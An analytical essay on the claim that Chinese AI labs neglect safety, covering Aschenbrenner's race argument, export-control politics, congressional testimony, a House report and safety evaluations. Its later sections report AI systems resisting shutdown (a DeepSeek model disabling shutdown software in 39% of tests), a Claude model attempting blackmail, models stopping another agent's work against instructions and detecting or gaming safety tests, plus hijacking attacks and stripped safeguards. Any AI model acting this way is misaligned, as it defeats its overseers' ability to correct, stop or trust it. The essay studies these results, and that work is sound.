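# The Claim That Chinese AI Labs Neglect Safety, and Its Use in Arguments for a US–China AI Race

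## What is the safety-neglect claim, and does Aschenbrenner make it?

The safety-neglect claim is that Chinese AI developers take less care than American ones to keep their models from causing serious harm. Americans who make it often use it to support the race argument, which is that the United States should build advanced AI faster, or slow China down, so that China does not get there first. They reason that very powerful AI is dangerous in careless hands, and that if the less careful developer gets there first, everyone is in danger, including people in the more careful developer's country. They conclude that the more careful developer has to win.

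"There" usually means superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers mean a slightly earlier point, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of what a skilled person does at a computer. The care in question is largely alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. If alignment fails in a powerful enough system, the result could be loss of control, meaning people can no longer correct or stop it. An open-weight model, a term that comes up often in discussions of China, is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and alter, safeguards included.

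### Four claims that get run together

The claim that China neglects AI safety can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

- Chinese labs do less safety work, and publish less of it. This is a claim about the present, and people can check a good part of it by counting research papers, published risk policies and system cards (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests). The count has an obvious hole in it, because a lab can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing.
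- Chinese models are less safe to use. Testers can give Chinese and American models the same dangerous requests and the same attacks, and compare. Open weights complicate the comparison: a tester who sets an open Chinese model against a closed American one is partly comparing two decisions about release.
- Chinese developers would cut corners near superintelligence. This is a forecast, so all the evidence is indirect. The most useful kind is probably what developers did in the past when safety cost them time or money, along with what their governments force them to do. It is also a comparison, which means asking the same about American labs.
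- China would not keep to an agreed slowdown. Here the evidence is China's record with other agreements, the chance that inspectors would catch a cheat, and how much the cheat would gain. Care with AI hardly matters. A very careful government might still break a pact because it expects the other side to break it first.

Publishing little safety research does not show that a lab would cut corners at the decisive moment. A regulator may prevent even a lab with no safety papers from skipping a test, and a lab that has published many could still skip one under pressure.

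### The argument of "The Free World Must Prevail"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In it, he predicts AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence before the end of the decade. His chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", gives one of the fullest versions of the race argument.

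Aschenbrenner starts from military power. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner billions of automated scientists, who might make a century of progress in weapons technology in under a decade. He uses the Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give an equally lopsided advantage, perhaps enough to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be launched. If AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), a lead of months might be enough. He grants that nobody knows how much friction would slow this down.

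Next he argues that China can compete, by building and by stealing. China can make 7-nanometre chips, which he estimates are only two or three times worse value for money than Nvidia's equivalents. In a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has, and he expects power to be the tightest limit on the largest computing clusters. American labs are ahead in algorithms, but he considers their security so poor that Chinese spies could steal their methods, or later the weights of a finished AGI. His assessment of Chinese models is now out of date. In 2024 he ranked them level with those of second-tier American labs at best, and said they were often copies of American open-source releases. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American systems.

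Aschenbrenner's next concern is who would hold the power. A dictator with superintelligence could police a country with obedient robots and near-perfect lie detection, and so prevent the kinds of coups and revolts that have brought down past dictatorships. Aschenbrenner says that he does not know what the right values are, so he wants the winner to be a society that can notice its mistakes and change course. This step of his argument assumes that Chinese developers would succeed at alignment, since he fears an army of machines that does exactly what one ruler wants.

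Aschenbrenner connects safety to the lead, the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of the other's. Today's alignment methods depend on people rating a model's answers. In the chapter *Superalignment*, he argues that this should stop working because no human rater can tell whether a million lines of code, in a language the AI has just invented, hide a back door. Developers may therefore have to pause, say for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of their computing power to alignment research. If its rival keeps going, a country two years ahead can pause for six months and still be first, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind.

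Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty in which the US and China both slow down "fanciful", because breaking out of it would be too easy and too advantageous. He compares it with nuclear arms control. Cutting tens of thousands of warheads to thousands was stable, since a country that secretly built more still faced annihilation. An agreement on zero warheads would be unstable, because the first country to cheat and build a few would dominate everyone else. If a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, any AI treaty looks unstable for the same reason.

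The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged this point in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), an interview released with the essay. Patel said that satellites can see data centres and their energy use, and that the buildings, unlike submarines, can't move, so the other side could detect cheating and if necessary bomb the site. Aschenbrenner answered that this vulnerability makes the period even more explosive, since whoever is behind has a reason to strike first. That is a fair worry, but it doesn't answer Patel's point about detection. A better reply would have been that satellites can't detect algorithmic improvements, which Aschenbrenner's own essay credits with at least half of AI progress.

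He does want a deal with China, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. He argues that the United States should then offer non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits of AI in return for limits on weapons and common safety rules. In the interview he added a fixed ratio of computing power to these terms, which AI systems would help enforce. Patel asked why a losing China wouldn't invade Taiwan or blow up an American data centre first. Aschenbrenner said that the United States would probably have to protect its data centres with the threat of nuclear retaliation, and called this a terrible option.

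### Where he mentions Chinese carelessness

None of those steps includes the premise that Chinese developers are careless. It appears once in "The Free World Must Prevail", in brackets, in the passage on theft. Aschenbrenner argues there that if China stole an AI that can do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion and, "[i]f they're willing to apply less caution" than the Americans, reach superintelligence first. This is a conditional claim about speed. The caution he has in mind includes "unreasonable regulation and delay", so he is imagining a competitor with fewer constraints of every kind, and the harm he identifies is that America would lose the race.

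He returns to the idea elsewhere, sometimes more strongly. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, he writes that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "may well" race through an intelligence explosion, "skipping all the safety precautions" that a responsible American project would hope to take. Later in the chapter, he writes that China "might not have the same caution slowing it down", again grouping good and bad caution together. In a footnote to *The Project*, the chapter where he predicts a government-run AGI effort, he argues against open-sourcing everything and warns that the CCP could build more and "apply less caution/regulation". The same chapter has the line closest to the safety-neglect claim. If private labs let their weights be stolen, he says, Americans will be "at the mercy of the CCP's and North Korea's safety precautions". He also told Patel that the Chinese "may have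 less caution, both good and bad caution".

So Aschenbrenner believes something like the forecast about corner-cutting, or at least thinks it likely enough to plan for. But he offers no evidence for it in any of these passages. He doesn't cite any Chinese lab's safety team, policy or test results. *Lock Down the Labs* is also a little unfair in comparing what China might do with what a responsible American project would *hope* to do.

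Chinese carelessness about safety matters most in a close race. Suppose the United States is two months ahead. If China would also stop for six months to work on safety, the United States could pause for nearly eight months and still finish first. If China would not stop, the United States must pause for less than two months to stay ahead. With a two-year lead, those limits would be 30 months and 24, and the difference would hardly matter for the six-month pause Aschenbrenner has in mind. Even in a close race, American behaviour depends on what Americans believe about China, so the United States would rush just as much if Washington mistook a careful China for a reckless one.

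On safety, Aschenbrenner mainly argues that both sides would become careless. In a tight race, he writes, the Americans would "almost certainly race, no holds barred", and developers would have no room to stop and fix things. He doesn't think American labs are careful now, either. In *Superalignment* he says that "no lab has demonstrated much of a willingness to make any costly tradeoffs" for safety. In *The Project* he worries that commercial competition could push all the labs through the intelligence explosion, which is one of his reasons for wanting the government to take over. These passages suggest he doesn't believe that American firms can be trusted with superintelligence while Chinese firms cannot.

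Aschenbrenner also allows for the opposite of the safety-neglect claim. He writes that the CCP may decide that AI threatens its rule "and impose stifling regulation", but that he wouldn't count on it. Richard Hanania, a political writer who reviewed the essay soon after it appeared, took that possibility much more seriously, drawing an analogy with biotechnology. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison for making a gene-edited baby, though people had predicted that China, free of Western scruples, would race ahead with genetically engineered babies. China also remains stricter than the United States on surrogacy and embryo selection. Hanania therefore gives some evidence of how Beijing treats an alarming technology, which Aschenbrenner does not. But it is a single analogy and not an especially close one, because the prison sentence followed an outcry among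 Western ethicists and no government in 2018 believed that gene-edited babies would decide the next war.

### How readers took the essay in 2024

The news site Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned that the essay relied on "lots of speculation and projection" but recommended it as a summary of what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying to each other. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarized Aschenbrenner's essay as a call for the United States to step up its efforts to beat China, and highlighted the sentence "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". He thought cooperation would serve American interests better. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, identified cheap new weapons of mass destruction as the primary threat in Aschenbrenner's account, ahead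 of misaligned AI.

Hanania's summary covers espionage and China's ability to mobilise resources but doesn't mention the safety habits of Chinese labs. He objected that the essay might bring about what it warned of, because Chinese officials often follow the West's lead and Beijing would probably treat AI as a military contest if Washington did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint in *The Leopold Model*, that Aschenbrenner never asks whether his own way of reasoning causes the race once both sides adopt it.

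In the last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner says that "American leadership is the only path to safe AGI". This is the best evidence that the safety-neglect claim is central to his argument, since taken alone it sounds like a judgement on the Chinese. But the reasons he has given by then are that a leader with time to spare can slow down, and that a leader with overwhelming power can make everyone else accept safety rules.

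### Which of the four claims he needs

Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on how much safety work Chinese labs publish or how their current models behave. If Chinese labs published more safety work than American ones, he would have no reason to change any step of the argument.

The forecast of corner-cutting near superintelligence helps Aschenbrenner's argument, but he could drop it too. If Chinese developers were exactly as careful as American ones, China could still steal the weights and outbuild the United States. The military advantage at stake would be just as large, and a dictator would still hold it if China won. If the rival were a careless democracy instead, Aschenbrenner would still worry about a close race, but he would lose the argument about authoritarian danger, which he writes about most passionately.

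Aschenbrenner's argument depends on some version of the claim that China would not keep to an agreed slowdown, because if a slowdown between near-equals could hold, both countries could buy time for alignment without either winning. His version is about incentives and applies to both governments. Each would be tempted to break out, and each would fear that the other was about to. He expects China to honour the deal he would offer after an American victory, so he doesn't think it breaks agreements by nature. Anyone who wants to argue for a race *because* Chinese labs are careless can therefore borrow his account of the stakes, but will have to find evidence of carelessness somewhere else.

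## How do export-control advocates and Congress use the claim?

The United States had been trying to slow China down for 20 months when Aschenbrenner published his essay. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department gave military use and surveillance as its reasons. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the administration also feared that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate for good. The first rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia got around them with the H800, which kept the computing power but exchanged data more slowly. A year after the first rules, Washington banned sales of that chip to China too. Americans now call these rules the export controls.

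### Buying time for safety

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is probably the AI industry's best-known advocate of export controls. He explained how they connect with safety in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology. If the two countries are about even, he said, both will rationally keep pushing because the economic and military value is so great, but a country that is ahead can take some care. It can get ahead by building faster, but that leaves less time to be careful. Export controls avoid this problem because they slow the rival instead. With a two-year lead, he said, America could spend six months making its own systems safe.

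This is close to Aschenbrenner's reasoning, and someone still has to use the lead to work on safety. Amodei wants to require that by law. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that outside experts test every large new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and that the government be able to block a release. He had told ChinaTalk that the usual objection to American safety laws, that China would jump ahead, was "absolutely correct". He sees export controls as a way for the US to adopt such laws without falling behind.

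The plan also needs a bigger lead than America has had lately. Amodei thought America could get a lead of two years at most. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave a lower figure in *Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to the House Select Committee on China. He estimated that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. On that estimate, a six-month pause would have used up the whole lead.

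The carelessness of Chinese labs plays a small part in this reasoning. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the countries were evenly matched, "we have to worry that what they build isn't safe", and in the same sentence he worried about Chinese domination, which he writes about far more. He said that if China had become more liberal, his view would be "completely different". A liberal China could have had equally careless labs, so he must care more about the government than about the labs' habits.

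Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, argues for export controls without accusing DeepSeek of neglecting safety. He calls its staff "smart, curious researchers" who are "beholden to an authoritarian government". He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both it and the US would have such AI, and China might take a commanding lead by turning more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it couldn't, only the US and its allies would have it, perhaps for long enough to make their advantage last. He thought smuggling could supply tens of thousands of chips but not millions.

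In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" in which democracies would build quickly together, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they changed sides. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents a newer version of this coalition. It compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and asks Congress to pass two export-control bills, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. On the danger from autocracies, it refers back to his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which warned of AI-powered tyranny.

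Amodei does rely on a form of the fourth claim, that China would not keep to an agreed slowdown. He told ChinaTalk that American companies can trust each other to take precautions because one law can bind them all, but no such law binds rival states. He said he wasn't there but understood that American officials who went to talk to China about AI safety had found little interest. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, and that only overwhelming evidence of danger would get both governments to stop.

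### The bioweapons test

In the same interview, Amodei made his harshest remark about Chinese safety. Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He added that he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be within a year or so.

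He gave no figures. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) gave some that June for an updated version of R1. Anthropic asked the new R1 and two Claude 4 models 24 expert-level questions about turning biological agents into weapons. R1 refused four, while the Claude models refused 13 and 12. R1 therefore refused about a third as often, but the Claude models still answered about half the questions. Representative Haley Stevens later wrote to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. He repeated the counts in his reply but did not correct her.

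R1 was also mostly less knowledgeable than Claude. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the new version of R1 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80, although R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one weapons evaluation. Clark concluded that neither version of R1 had abilities that created "materially new national security risks". These results are decent evidence that one Chinese company's models were less safe to use in early 2025, weaker evidence about how that company would behave near superintelligence, and almost no evidence about other Chinese labs.

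Anthropic ran the test itself, and it has a lot of money at stake. Chinese open-weight models are gaining ground with American businesses because they can be cheaper than Anthropic's and OpenAI's products and nearly as good, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Rules that restrict Chinese competitors' access to chips therefore help Anthropic. The company also has ties to the government officials who made those rules. Transformer lists Tarun Chhabra, who was Anthropic's head of national security by December 2025, among the officials behind the 2022 controls. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had become the world's fourth most valuable private company.

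ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translated a Chinese commentator who agreed that AI safety mattered but warned against people using it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain everything Amodei says. He told ChinaTalk he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and the testing law he wants would also apply to Anthropic.

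### What Congress heard

Clark's testimony also has the clearest statement of the safety-neglect claim in these hearings. He told the Select Committee that Anthropic could reduce the risk of misuse through testing and controls, and that systems from companies like DeepSeek had "the same risks, but without the interventions". He said the interventions he did see mostly made the models follow Communist Party doctrine. He added that DeepSeek, unlike every leading American lab, had published no policy requiring it to test for dangerous abilities. His evidence supports the claims that DeepSeek published less safety work and that its models were less safe to use. But he wrote about "Chinese models" in general and named only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek.

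Clark's argument about accidents, meaning actions that an AI's developers never intended, was weaker. He cited an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, acting as an office assistant, found emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, it tried to blackmail him. Clark said that models from every major lab did similar things. He then told the committee, "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Read literally, this means only that Americans have no control over Chinese labs, which is true however careful those labs are. If he meant that Chinese labs can't manage the problem themselves, the experiment doesn't support him, because it shows an American model misbehaving.

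The other speakers at that hearing, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), mostly made other arguments. The chairman, John Moolenaar, and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, both argued that China must not lead. Moolenaar talked about censorship, theft and smuggled chips, and wanted a law requiring sellers to verify where advanced chips are. Mahnken expected China to use AI to control its people, and warned that America could lose if it "take[s] counsel of our fears" and slows down.

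The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, was the most worried about loss of control. He said that an AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, described two races. He wanted America to win the first, an ordinary contest with China for wealth and power. He called the second, the race to superintelligence, "humanity against time". He thought a hostile country with superintelligence would be especially dangerous, but he feared that people could lose control of it whoever built it. He asked for a classified programme to measure that risk and, if uncontrollable AI seemed close, narrow talks with Beijing about safeguards that each side could verify.

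A year later, speakers in Congress talked mostly about power, and in the remarks quoted here none of them mentioned how careful Chinese labs are. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that the country "cannot afford to let China or any other adversary gain a technological edge". David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told Elizabeth Warren that she should be "very worried" about advanced chips reaching China, because they would strengthen its military and its companies. Senator Jim Banks said the leader in AI would "command the high ground in military power", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Magnier (2026), in *US must act quickly to counter China’s growing tech progress, lawmakers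 told*, reported that Piero Tozzi of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told a House round table on 14 July that China was a "systemic rival" that wanted to set the world's technical standards.

Some leadership claims use the language of safety or morality. Transformer quotes a post in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Banks called the contest a "moral race" at a June event on export controls, where the House Foreign Affairs chairman, Brian Mast, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Bessent's statement sounds like the safety-neglect claim, but whether it is true doesn't depend on how careful Chinese labs are.

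In June, the think tank CNAS (2026) warned that AI agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. In the subtitle of its press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

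The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee spent seven months on the inquiry. They took documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also had classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies and academics. The companies were examples, not a sample. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of them had broken the law. The chairmen reached five findings:

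1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and nobody can easily track it, since downloading one requires no contract with its developer. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day with customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the main online library of open models.
2. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
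3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger model. US agencies concluded in September that six leading Chinese developers had done this to American models on an industrial scale.
4. Beijing uses free release, state money and low prices to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge. Some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms.
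5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want a programme to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and a list of the AI components inside each product. They would bar Chinese models from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver, from federal systems and contract work. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically and to punish unauthorised distillation.

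The chairmen's main comparison, with Huawei, is an argument about dependence. Congress later paid billions to remove the Chinese company's cheap network equipment. The chairmen come closest to the safety-neglect claim when they discuss cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese lab, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model refused roughly 95% of harmful requests as released. Bot Mutiny reports that spending an estimated $4,400 lowered its refusal rate to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also cite break-ins at South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

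This is a serious argument, but I would separate it from the charge of carelessness in training. A 95% refusal rate suggests that somebody at Zhipu worked on safeguards. The safeguards failed because anyone with the weights can train them away. The chairmen show that it is dangerous to release a model this capable, as Zhipu chose to do.

The same objection applies to the chairmen's first remedy. An American open-weight model as good at hacking as Zhipu's would be about as easy to strip of its safeguards. A federal programme could test its models and hold back the dangerous ones, but then American companies would still have a reason to download Zhipu's.

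Beijing also may not want everything released. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping praised open source in a July 2026 speech, then called for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. The chairmen themselves mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

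None of the five findings is about loss of control. The foreword describes superintelligence as something America is "racing to build" while China closes the gap with "stolen intelligence". Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an outside supporter of the report, complained about carelessness by Americans, not by Chinese labs. He said that companies and utilities would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money, as quoted by Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

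### The same rival, the opposite policy

Other Americans argue that the United States should regulate AI less because China will not restrain itself. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

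Opponents of California's SB 1047 had used the same reasoning in 2024. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. A campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Transformer traces the tactic back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. (Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, which is on the other side of several of these fights.)

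This use of the race argument is hard to reconcile with the safety-neglect claim. If America should win because its developers are more careful, removing the rules that keep them careful weakens the reason for wanting them to win. Sacks can avoid this problem by giving other reasons why China must not lead, such as its military or its form of government, but he can't also treat American care as a fixed advantage.

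Nvidia reaches a third conclusion, that America should sell China more chips. Nvidia, which profits from chip sales, has called export controls "misguided". It argues that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and that those sales will fund Huawei's efforts to catch up. Sacks agrees that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) adds that scarcity may have led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently.

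Amodei has answers to both points. He says the controls didn't make DeepSeek innovate, because it had enough chips to train a strong model anyway. On Huawei, he told ChinaTalk that China will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period will end by 2030. So he and Nvidia disagree mainly about how quickly Chinese chips will improve and how soon very powerful AI will arrive, and evidence about how careful Chinese labs are wouldn't settle either question.

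## What does the evidence show about safety work at Chinese labs?

Aschenbrenner gave no evidence that Chinese labs are careless, and nearly all of Clark's evidence concerned one company, DeepSeek. Researchers have since counted what Chinese developers publish and tested how their models behave, and in the autumn of 2026 several of the companies changed their practices.

### What the labs publish

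SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It matched a published result to a specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models (1.1% of all models) had a result published by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

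The nine may matter more than the 31 because many of these companies release open weights, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A test result that appears a month after launch comes too late to change the decision to release the weights.

The 3.6% figure is probably less damning than it looks. The total averages about 95 models per company, far more than the number of flagship models any of them has released, so it almost certainly includes small models and minor variants that few developers anywhere would write a system card for. The count also starts in 2021, before American labs routinely published system cards, and China Economic Review gives no American figure for comparison. The labs may also have tested their models privately, and they have to do some testing because China's internet regulator sets its own safety tests.

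Looking at a company's flagship model avoids the problem of variants. In June 2026 Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, its best model and probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. Zhipu published coding scores for it. But the company published no benchmark results for the model's safeguards, resistance to attack or hacking ability, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. This is evidence about only one model.

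For a comparison between countries, the best source is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. These are the overall grades, with three of the six areas that make them up:

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
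|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

The institute concludes that poor safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", because one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. This slightly understates the difference between American and Chinese companies. If Google DeepMind counts as American, one of the five American companies failed, compared with one of the three Chinese companies, and every Chinese company scored below Meta. The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese companies about 0.7, on a scale where a C is 2 and a D is 1. But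 the gap between Anthropic (2.66) and xAI (0.65) is larger than the gap between the two averages. xAI also scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba, so the scores do not show that every American lab is more careful than every Chinese one.

The grades also depend on what companies disclose. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, and the experts couldn't give credit for tests they didn't know about. Zhipu did answer and still got an F for risk assessment. None of the three had published a safety framework, a policy setting out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Chinese companies did better on current harms. That area includes safety benchmarks, on which Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher than Meta.

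The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), they had praised practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. By 2026 they were describing reliance on government guidance to address the danger from highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

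They also criticized the leading American labs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases because competitors might not pause. This is some of the most direct evidence available about how labs treat demanding safety promises under pressure, and it concerns American companies. Chinese labs with no published framework had fewer commitments to weaken.

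### How the models behave

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used well-known tricks for getting past refusals. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, without any obviously malicious framing, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

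CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent is handling for somebody else, such as an email. None of the publicly available attacks worked. When CAISI's software tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

These results help in assessing CNAS's warning that DeepSeek agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. The figure comes from a CAISI evaluation published in September 2025 and concerns hijacking, not harmful requests from users. CAISI compared R1-0528, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1, with leading American models of the time. When CNAS repeated the figure in June 2026, it therefore applied to one company's model that was about a year old. That same month Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which resisted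 every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. GLM-5.2 is no longer Zhipu's newest model either, as the programmer Simon Willison has noted the release of GLM-5.4.

Weak safeguards don't necessarily show carelessness, because some of the gap comes from open release. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters that screen for dangerous requests. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu may use on its hosted service. This is a fair test of what attackers could get, since they can download the weights too, but a less fair test of how hard Zhipu tried to make the model safe.

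A lack of money probably also limits safety work. Safety testing needs computing power and expert staff, and Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese labs earn little at home from chatbots and other text services, so they increasingly depend on foreign customers. A poor lab may care about safety and still do less safety work. Its weak safeguards would be just as dangerous as a careless lab's, but the remedy would be different, because outsiders could share safety methods and tests with a lab that wanted them.

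Neither explanation rules out low effort. Other Chinese developers also publish their weights, and their models did worse than GLM-5.2 on biology and hijacking. Open release can't explain that difference, so the labs must differ in effort, skill or resources, and some could probably have done better.

Chinese testers are also finding problems. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, rated 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's and two of DeepSeek's. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that one model got the best rating, "controllable risk", while three were rated low risk, nine medium and two high. The ratings show that a state body is willing to criticise the country's best-known models, but CAICT usually leaves out the names, so the companies avoid most of the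 embarrassment.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 tests of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. It ran them without money or special access from DeepSeek. When the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere. Fangcun still found it safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one on blackmail.

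These results are worrying, and they concern loss of control more directly than refusal counts do. AsiaOne gives no American rates for the same tests, so the results aren't evidence that Chinese models are worse than American ones. American models have also failed tests of this kind, as in the blackmail experiment Clark described to Congress.

Fangcun added that the model often seemed to realise it was being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that the lab Neo Research had also found this awareness in DeepSeek's V4 Pro and in Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that it had risen from almost nothing to near the level of American models within a few months.

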